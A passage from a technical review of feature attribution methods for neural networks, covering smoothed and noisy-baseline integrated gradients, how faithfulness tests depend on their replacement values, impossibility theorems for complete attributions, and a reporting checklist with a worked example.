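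Smoothed IG still gives zero attribution to a feature that the model ignores. Unlike IG, though, it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. For example, if the model is x₁² and x₁ is 0 in both, IG gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and smoothed IG gives it s².

### Drawing the baselines from around the input

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the noisy copies as baselines instead, averaging IG over x' = x + e. This is expected gradients with a distribution centred on the input, a choice that Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe as common. By completeness in expectation, the attributions add up to

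f(x) − E[f(x + e)],

the model at x minus the smoothed model at x. The baseline no longer represents an absent feature, so the total measures only how far the output at x stands out from the outputs around it.

For a linear model, feature i's attribution for one baseline is its weight times −eᵢ. This averages to zero, so every feature gets zero attribution, however large its weight. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), feature 1's attribution for one baseline is −e₁(2 + e₂)/2, which also averages to zero when the errors are independent. The same holds for feature 2, so both features get zero attribution even though setting either one to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

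The general result, which is derived here and not in the article, takes three steps. First, write a point on the line as x + te, where t is 0 at the input and 1 at the baseline. Feature i changes by −eᵢ from baseline to input, so

shareᵢ = −∫₀¹ E[eᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + te)] dt.

Next, apply Stein's lemma, which is integration by parts for Gaussian noise. It replaces the factor eᵢ with s² and a derivative with respect to eᵢ. Differentiating the slope at x + te gives t times the second derivative, so

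shareᵢ = −s² ∫₀¹ t × E[∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x + te)] dt.

Finally, if the second derivative hardly changes within the reach of the noise, it can come out of the integral. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which leaves

shareᵢ ≈ −(s²/2) × ∂²f/∂xᵢ² (x).

Each share is therefore about minus half the noise variance times the output's second derivative with respect to that feature. It is positive where the output peaks along that feature, negative where it dips, and zero where the output is linear, however steep the slope. For x₁² the second derivative is 2, so feature 1 gets −s², even though it produces the entire output.

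A formula from Deng and colleagues leads to the same answer. To second order, it expresses an IG attribution as the sum of a slope term, half the feature's own curvature term, and half of each interaction with another feature. Independent noise makes the slope and interaction terms average to zero, leaving only the curvature term. They recommend this distribution because it treats light and dark pixels alike, but it also removes the slope term from the average.

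In a ReLU network, the second derivative is zero except at kinks, where it doesn't exist, so the approximation fails there. In the one-variable example with s = 0.2, the share is 0.08 at the kink, x = 1, and nearly 0 at x = 0.5, where the output still rises steadily with the feature.

### Keeping the noise inside the pixel range

All of this assumes unbounded noise. The article keeps its baselines within the valid pixel range, which changes the result. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a program redraws any baseline value outside that range. Every baseline for a white pixel is then darker than the pixel. With s = 0.2, the average difference is 0.16, so in a linear model a white pixel's attribution is 0.16 times its weight. A black pixel's attribution is −0.16 times its weight, and a mid-grey pixel's is close to zero.

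Under this rule, the running example's shares rise from (0, 0) to (0.147, 0.147), only because both features are at the upper limit. As s grows, the baseline approaches uniform noise over the whole range and depends less on the input. The article's ablation tests used s = 1, which is wide if its pixel values span only one or two units, so those results are probably weak evidence about narrow noise around the input.

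Without a limit on the noise, SmoothGrad and smoothed IG can sample inputs outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle in SmoothGrad maps to these samples and puts their contribution at up to 12.6%. Limiting the noise avoids them, but the average is then no longer exactly the gradient of a model smoothed with Gaussian noise.

### Two similar formulas

The article compares its input-centred baseline with a version of SmoothGrad that multiplies each slope by the noisy input. In the notation used here, the two averages are

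- E[−eᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + te)], with t random between 0 and 1, for the input-centred baseline;
- E[(xᵢ + eᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + e)] for SmoothGrad × input.

The article's version of the first formula is missing the minus sign, which flips the sign of every attribution. The error doesn't show in the article's maps because they plot absolute values.

The article describes the formulas as quite similar, differing in the multiplier and in where on the line each method takes the slope. But the multiplier determines whether the slope contributes to the attribution at all. The term with xᵢ is gradient × input for the smoothed model, and the formula for the input-centred baseline has no such term. The table gives exact averages at (1, 1) for s = 0.2, without limits on the noise.

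| Model | IG, zero baseline | Smoothed IG, zero baseline | Input-centred baseline | SmoothGrad × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| x₁x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| x₁² | (1, 0) | (1.04, 0) | (−0.04, 0) | (2.08, 0) |

The article also uses the similarity to suggest why SmoothGrad maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a network can rely on one pixel and neglect the others. Independent noise breaks this correlation, and the article suggests that the network can no longer rely on a single pixel.

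That account is doubtful, because adding noise to the input doesn't retrain the network. If f = x₁ and pixel 2 is always a near copy of pixel 1, SmoothGrad gives (1, 0) at any noise level, so pixel 2 gets no credit. Smilkov and colleagues originally conjectured that averaging cancels rapid fluctuations in the slopes, an explanation that doesn't depend on retraining. They also mention that noise may affect different textures differently.

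### How a zero attribution can still produce a map

Sampling error probably helps explain why input-centred baselines produce recognisable maps even when the exact attributions are close to zero. For a linear model, the average attribution over k draws has a standard deviation of |wᵢ| × s/√k, where wᵢ is the feature's weight and s is the standard deviation of the noise. A map of absolute values, rescaled to fill the colour range, is then brightest where the weights are largest. It looks like a speckled gradient map, although its values are all sampling error.

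The article used 500 draws for its maps. In the running example with s = 0.2, the true value of each share is 0, but 500 draws give it a typical size of 0.009 and a random sign. Running the program again with a different random seed reveals these sampling errors, because their signs can change while those of real attributions stay the same.

SmoothTaylor, a closely related method, may benefit from the same effect. It averages x − z times the model's slope at z over noisy points z around x (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*). By Stein's lemma, the exact average is −s² times the smoothed model's second derivative, about twice the value for an input-centred baseline. This average is again zero for a linear model and for x₁x₂.

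Goh and colleagues say that SmoothTaylor "loosely" satisfies completeness. They assume that the model's output at each noisy point is almost the same as at x, so the total to be divided among the features is close to zero. They nevertheless found that SmoothTaylor identified influential regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs better than IG did. Their test used 100 to 200 noisy points and ranked 15-by-15-pixel squares by average absolute attribution. Averaging the absolute values of the random errors in a square's 225 attributions gives a fairly good estimate of how steep the model is there, so a method could do well on this test even if its exact attributions were almost zero.

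### When smoothing provably helps

Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about averaging any attribution method over noisy inputs with a fixed noise distribution. The first concerns max-sensitivity:

max-sensitivity of the smoothed method at x ≤ average max-sensitivity of the original method at x + e.

The proof requires the noise to shift with the input, so its distribution must have the same shape around every input. Unbounded Gaussian noise meets this condition, but noise cut off at black and white does not.

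The bound is an average over the input's surroundings, and smoothing can make a stable point less stable. For the plain gradient in the one-variable ReLU example, with a radius of 0.1 and s = 0.5, smoothing reduces max-sensitivity at the kink from 1 to 0.08. But it raises max-sensitivity from 0 to 0.05 at x = 0.5, where the slope was constant within the radius.

The second theorem concerns infidelity for a random perturbation I and uses two constants. M is the mean squared error, over all noisy copies z and all perturbations, from using the attribution weights at z to predict the model's response at x.

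- C₁ is the mean squared difference between the model's responses at z and at x, divided by M. It is small when the model responds to I in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood.
- C₂ is the fraction of M that remains if the errors are averaged over the copies before squaring. It is never above 1, and it is small when errors at different copies cancel.

Both constants take the largest value over all inputs x. The theorem states that

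infidelity of the smoothed method at x ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original method at x + e.

The paper allows C₁ to be as large as 1/√2, or about 0.71, but the proof holds only for C₁ < 1/4. The proof divides by 1 − 2√C₁, which is positive only in that range. At C₁ = 0.71 this factor is −0.68, so the theorem would put a negative upper limit on a mean of squares, which can't be negative.

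Using the triangle inequality at that step easily fixes the proof. It replaces 1 − 2√C₁ with (1 − √C₁)², which gives a slightly tighter bound and works for any C₁ below 1. With C₁ = 0.04, the corrected theorem guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average infidelity if C₂ is below 0.64. But both constants are maxima over every possible input, so they are hard to compute for a real network. This makes the theorem more useful for explaining why smoothing can help than for guaranteeing an improvement in practice.

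Yeh and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a function of two features, a and b. Let n be the distance between a and b, rounded down to a whole number (the paper's definition omits the rounding, but its figures require it). Then

f = max(a, b) − n/2 if n is even, and f = min(a, b) + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd.

At (20, 11.9), n is 8, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1), n is 7 and the gradient is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, but the gradient at (20, 11.9) predicts no change. Averaged over a very wide region, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. But a tiny change in b at (20, 11.9) leaves the output unchanged, as the original gradient predicts and the smoothed one does not. The noise therefore has to match the size of the changes that the attribution is meant to predict.

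The paper's experiments on handwritten digits are consistent with this. As the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. For IG on ImageNet, moderate smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity (from 0.93 to 0.48) and barely changed infidelity (from 0.24 to 0.23).

### SmoothGrad against IG in 2026

Myana and colleagues, who proposed Entropy-Regularized IG, also tested SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 copies. The table gives insertion scores (from the pixel-restoring test described earlier) and overlap with the object's outline. Higher is better for both.

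| Network | Insertion, SmoothGrad | Insertion, IG | Overlap, SmoothGrad | Overlap, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.183 | 0.395 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.359 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.077 | 0.169 | 0.136 | 0.083 |
| ViT-Base | 0.367 | 0.535 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| EVA-02 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.104 | 0.053 |
| DeiT3 | 0.429 | 0.644 | 0.030 | 0.021 |

On every network, SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score of the six methods but followed the object's outline better than IG. A map can evidently look more sensible to a person while ranking the pixels less well for the network. One likely reason for the worse ranking is that SmoothGrad measures slopes near the complete photograph, where the class score has often levelled off, whereas IG also covers the part of the line from baseline to photograph where the score climbs.

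These scores don't contradict the smoothing theorems, which compare a method with its own smoothed version. The table compares smoothed gradients with IG and doesn't include unsmoothed gradients.

Myana and colleagues did compare IG with smoothed IG, but only for stability and noise in the maps. They used ten noisy copies with 20 integration steps each, to match the 200 steps of ordinary IG. Smoothing lowered max-sensitivity on all six networks, from 0.69 to 0.28 on ResNet101. Relative input stability, which accounts for the size of the attributions, improved on the three transformers but worsened on the other three, rising from 30 to 141 on ResNet101 (lower is better). Ten copies is a small sample, so sampling error may explain some of the worsening.

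### Where to put the noise

The noise belongs on whichever quantity is uncertain, and its size should match that uncertainty.

| What is uncertain | What to average over | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|
| The input | noisy inputs, with a fixed baseline | smoothed model at x, minus f(x') |
| The baseline | noisy baselines, with a fixed input | f(x), minus the mean output over the baselines |
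| Both | independent draws of each | smoothed model at x, minus the mean output over the baselines |
| Neither | nothing | f(x) − f(x') |

For a blood-sugar reading from an imprecise meter, the noise level s should be the meter's stated error rather than a value such as 10% of the range, chosen because it produces clean pictures.

If neither the input nor the baseline is uncertain, plain IG is sufficient. If its map looks too speckled, one can smooth a copy for display and take the attribution values from the original. Baselines centred on the input suit none of the four cases. They are useful only for testing whether the output at x is a local peak or dip, and the attributions then need to be labelled as serving that purpose.

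## Judging the attributions and reporting them

Replacing a clean baseline with a noisy one changes the attributions, so the user has to check whether the new ones are better. A small completeness gap doesn't show that they are, because IG closes the gap for any baseline given enough steps. A map that looks right doesn't show it either. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares expected gradients with a blurred edge detector on the digits whose corner brightness revealed the correct answer. The edge detector traces the digit, as a person would expect, but the network had relied on the corner.

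Most researchers test attributions by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. Examples are infidelity tests and ablation tests, which remove features in order of attribution. Each test needs its own reference, separate from the attribution's baseline.

### Tests that share a baseline with the method

An ablation test has to put something in place of the features it removes. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, warns that the choice of replacement significantly affects the score.

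A linear model shows the problem. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ with input (0.6, 1), replacing feature 1 with 0 lowers the output by 1.2 and replacing feature 2 with 0 lowers it by 1.0, so feature 1 should rank first. If the test replaces features with 0.5 instead, the output falls by 0.2 and 0.5, so feature 2 should rank first. IG gives the same numbers, (1.2, 1.0) with a baseline of 0 for both features and (0.2, 0.5) with a baseline of 0.5 for both. Each baseline therefore ranks the features correctly only in the test that uses the same replacement value.

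Randomising the baseline doesn't remove the circularity. Baselines drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so for this model expected gradients also gives (0.2, 0.5). These attributions score better than those from a zero baseline when the test fills in 0.5 or uniform noise, and worse when it fills in zeros.

*Back to the Baseline* proposes judging the replacement by how well it removes information and avoids producing images too unlike the training data. The paper uses feature visualisation, which synthesises images from a network's responses, to generate a replacement that balances these two aims better than existing ones. This improves the test, but it presumably still favours attributions computed from a similar reference.

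Infidelity depends on its perturbations in the same way. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the unrescaled weights (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) have infidelities of 0 and 0.25 if each perturbation sets one feature to zero. If each perturbation moves the whole input to a noisy zero baseline with s = 0.5, the infidelities are 1.56 and 0.19, so the order reverses.

Scoring every candidate baseline under every replacement is more informative. If a randomised baseline scores best only when the test draws replacements from that baseline's own distribution, or uses the distribution's mean, the test has not shown any improvement. Scoring best under the replacement used by a competing baseline is much better evidence.

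### The ablation tests on 1,000 photographs

The tests in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* partly matched this design. They replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or blurred values and tracked the correct class's score as a fraction of its original value, with a random ranking as the control. Training-data and uniform-noise baselines did well under both replacements.

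The result with mean replacement is partly circular because the training images average to the mean image. Blurring matches neither distribution, so the good result with blurring is stronger evidence.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee doubted their own tests for several reasons. They had not tried replacing pixels with uniform noise or with another photograph, either of which might have favoured the matching baseline. They had chosen the width of the blur and the spread of the Gaussian noise somewhat arbitrarily. When single pixels are removed, much of their value can be inferred from their neighbours. Removing a whole box avoids this problem, but the near-tie with random maps in that test may only reflect that the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

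Retraining the network on the altered pictures answers the objection that scores may fall only because such pictures are unfamiliar, but it can make a correct attribution look wrong. Suppose two features carry the same information and the network uses only the first. An attribution that credits only the first is correct, yet a network retrained without the first would use the second and perform as well as before.

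Another common check compares the attributions for a trained network with those for the same network with random weights, on the assumption that they should differ. The article's counterexample is a set of digits with scattered noise whose brightness encodes the answer. On these images, expected gradients gives similar maps for both networks, even though the trained one is over 99% accurate. The check is still useful on ordinary data, but failing it doesn't prove a method is broken.

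### How well the tests agreed in 2022

Gevaert and colleagues measured whether such tests agree. They took 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets and scored 14 attribution methods with metrics that included deletion, insertion, max-sensitivity and two versions of infidelity, one with the noisy baseline. Most pairs of metrics correlated only weakly, including those involving infidelity. A method may therefore score well on noisy-baseline infidelity and badly on deletion, or vice versa.

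Scores from the same metric with different replacements agreed much better. On ImageNet, deletion scores with the mean value and with blurring had a rank correlation of 0.87. Insertion scores with the mean value and with random noise had a lower correlation of 0.54. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that repeating a metric with several replacements is largely redundant.

That advice is hard to reconcile with the linear example, but the two results concern different measurements. Gevaert and colleagues correlated the scores and then averaged the correlations over the methods. If a replacement gave one method the same advantage on every image, these correlations would stay high even though the ranking of the methods changed. Someone comparing baselines should therefore still vary the replacement.

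Most metrics also ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, and no metric was the most consistent on every dataset. The benchmark is old and its largest network was a ResNet18, so its ranking of methods matters less now than its advice to run a small pilot on one's own data and then keep the metrics that rank methods consistently without duplicating one another.

### Opposite verdicts on the same explanation

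Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use an example with no sampling error to rule out noisy measurement as the explanation for weak correlations. The example is a model with four features, each either on or off. Its output is 20 when all four are on and 0 when all are off. Turning off each feature on its own lowers the output from 20 by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively.

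Three attribution vectors are scored on infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is computed here by turning off one feature at a time. Sufficiency is the fall in output when only the two top-ranked features stay on, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when only those two are turned off, so higher is better.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
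|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different vector first, and the vector with a perfect infidelity score comes last on the other two criteria. It correctly predicts the effect of switching off a single feature, but features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 without the others. None of the three vectors is complete, since they sum to 18, 10 and 10, and completeness requires 20.

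Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria test different claims, though people call all of them faithfulness. They describe each of eight criteria by three choices: which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They say that no criterion is correct in general, and that anyone who picks one has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

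American lenders must notify rejected applicants of the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by Shapley values measured from an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues think the reference should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the applicant was refused instead of approved. The official guidance describes comparisons with the average applicant at or just above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. Anyone using a randomised baseline must also choose which population to sample from, and a faithfulness score cannot determine which population is appropriate.

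Dividing a joint effect can also hide a useful reason. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice listing the top two reasons leaves both out. Yet correcting either one would lower the score by 4, more than correcting missed payments or recent applications would. IG splits the effect the same way if the joint effect is a product x₁x₂.

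Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit.

### What an attribution can't reveal about small changes

A rejected applicant wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods, the attribution alone doesn't allow anyone to answer this reliably. The family consists of the methods that satisfy two conditions:

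- **Completeness:** the attributions satisfy completeness in expectation for any baseline distribution.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

This linearity is narrower than the usual axiom about weighted sums of models. The paper defines IG as an average over a distribution of baselines, which makes it expected gradients. A fixed baseline is the special case where the distribution has a single point. The theorem therefore still applies when the baseline is randomised.

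The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline distribution sometimes falls outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The model class must contain functions with any chosen behaviour inside that neighbourhood and linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition when the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

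Now suppose a user wants to decide between two local behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", using only the attributions. Specificity is the probability of a correct decision for the worst-case model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. A coin toss, at one half each, already reaches that limit.

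### Two models, one attribution

An example with one feature shows why. Let the feature's value be 1, and let the baseline be 0 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. The user wants to know how the output responds when the feature moves by up to 0.2. The table describes three models.

| Model | Output for x up to 0.8 | Output for x above 0.8 | Slope at x = 1 | Mean output at the baseline | Attribution |
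|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5x | 2 − x | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 − x/4 | x | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three models return 1 at the input. The noise almost never reaches 0.8, so the means are accurate to more than four decimal places. Because there is only one feature, every complete method must return the attributions in the last column. Small ReLU networks can compute all three models. Model B, for example, is 1.5x − 2.5 × ReLU(x − 0.8).

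Raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9, though both have an attribution of 1. Suppose the user answers "rising" with probability p when shown an attribution of 1. The answer is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, so the user's average accuracy across the two models is 1/2 for any p. Model C shows the opposite failure, since it behaves exactly like A near the input but has an attribution of 0.

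Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general theorem in the same way. For any local behaviour and any target attribution, they adjust the function's slope outside the neighbourhood until the mean baseline output gives the target. To handle more features, they add up one such function per feature, which linearity allows.

The theorem covers worst cases, and trained networks may behave better. The paper therefore also studies an average case, using the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For certain baseline distributions, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope in between 25% and 50% of the models. The proof requires the baseline to have a mean of zero, but the statement of the result omits this condition.

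For n = 2, the share of wrong signs is 15% with a clean zero baseline. With noise around zero, it rises to 16% at a standard deviation of 0.2 and 31% at 0.8. In this family of models, a wider baseline distribution makes the sign a worse guide to the slope.

### The experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five sets of tabular data (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three sets of images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test examples per network. They used the attributions to answer two questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range:

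- Does raising the feature give a higher output than lowering it?
- Does the output respond to the feature unusually strongly, compared with the responses for other examples?

They obtained the true answers by running the networks on 20 altered copies of each example. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around the input, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, every method was close to guessing.

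SHAP used 100 training examples as its baseline on the tabular data, so the experiments included a randomised baseline, though not expected gradients. IG used fixed baselines. A baseline of zeros, which was the average example in the tabular data, generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values. IG also used only 20 integration steps, so numerical error may explain part of its poor performance. But it can't explain the failures on images, where the plain gradient, which needs no integration, did no better.

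### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a limit on every feature attribution method. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature.

The least-squares fit to a noisy baseline also falls outside, because it breaks both conditions. For x₁² at (1, 1), its shares added up to 0.667 instead of 0.75, and half of that went to a feature that the model ignores. A similar construction still works against the method, so falling outside is not an advantage. The method runs the model only at the input and at noisy baselines, so two models that agree at those points get the same weights, even if they behave differently right beside the input.

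For example, model B can be changed so that it equals x up to 0.6, climbs steeply to 1.2 at 0.8 and then falls as before. With noise of 0.2, the least-squares share is then 1.00 for both models, although at x = 1 model B's output falls and model A's rises. LIME also uses least squares, but it samples around the input, and the question is about the model's behaviour there.

### Accounting for an output and predicting a change

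A defender of completeness can reply that the attributions are meant to account for the difference between f(x) and the average baseline output, not to predict small changes. They do this correctly in the three-model example, where the outputs of A and B are 1 above their baseline averages and C's output equals its average. Sarpong and Commey similarly call dependence on the baseline a failure only when the researcher doesn't name the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution.

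The reply works for a single feature. With several features, completeness fixes the total, but a convention still determines how joint effects are divided. The credit example also shows that a correct account can omit the reason an applicant most needs. And in practice, people do read attributions as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying clinical trials who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

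For questions about changes, they recommend running the model on the changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. Three evenly spaced test values are enough, because every point in the range is within 0.0084 of one of them, so if the output moves by 0.01 anywhere, it must also move at the nearest test value. If the output can change ten times as fast, the user needs 26 values.

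The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a better than 90% chance of detecting a response takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is still practical for many models, but testing every combination of pixels in a photograph is not.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The first three items define the question: the model and output explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline or its distribution. The next four define the method: how it represents absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms it satisfies, and the number of samples with their seeds and uncertainty. The last three cover the evidence: a check such as randomising the network's weights, one measure each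 of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

A study with a noisy baseline needs to report the spread of its attributions under baseline noise separately, because the checklist's stability measures, such as max-sensitivity, mainly concern changes to the input. It also needs to report the replacement value used for any ablation score. The survey warns that these scores depend on that value, but one of the checklist's worked examples gives an insertion score of 0.74 without specifying what filled the missing pixels.

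The table applies the main items to the running example. Its attributions are exact averages, and those from a real run would differ from them by about the standard error.

| Item | Running example |
|---|---|
| Quantity explained | raw output of x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with signed attributions, not rescaled |
| Method | expected gradients |
| Baseline distribution | independent Gaussian noise around (0, 0), not clipped |
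| Noise level | standard deviation of 0.2 in each feature, the assumed measurement error |
| Samples | 100 baselines with 10 midpoints each (1,000 gradients), plus the random seed |
| Attributions | 0.50 and 0.50, with a standard error of 0.014 each |
| Completeness gap | typically 0.004, against a required total of 1 |
| Spread over single noisy baselines | 0.143 for each share, 0.040 for the total |
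| Spread under equal input noise, baseline fixed at zero | 0.143 for each share, 0.286 for the total |
| Result if the true centre is (0.2, −0.2) | 0.32 and 0.72, with a total of 1.04 |
| Infidelity for the same noisy baseline, without rescaling | 0.022 (the lowest possible is 0.021) |
| Direct query | setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1 |

The standard error and the spread are easy to confuse. Drawing 10,000 baselines instead of 100 would cut the standard error from 0.014 to 0.0014 but leave the spread at 0.143, because the spread describes how much the shares vary between single measurements of the baseline. More draws wouldn't correct a misplaced centre either.

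The direct query is for readers who plan to act on the result. Each feature has an attribution of 0.50, but removing either one eliminates the whole output.
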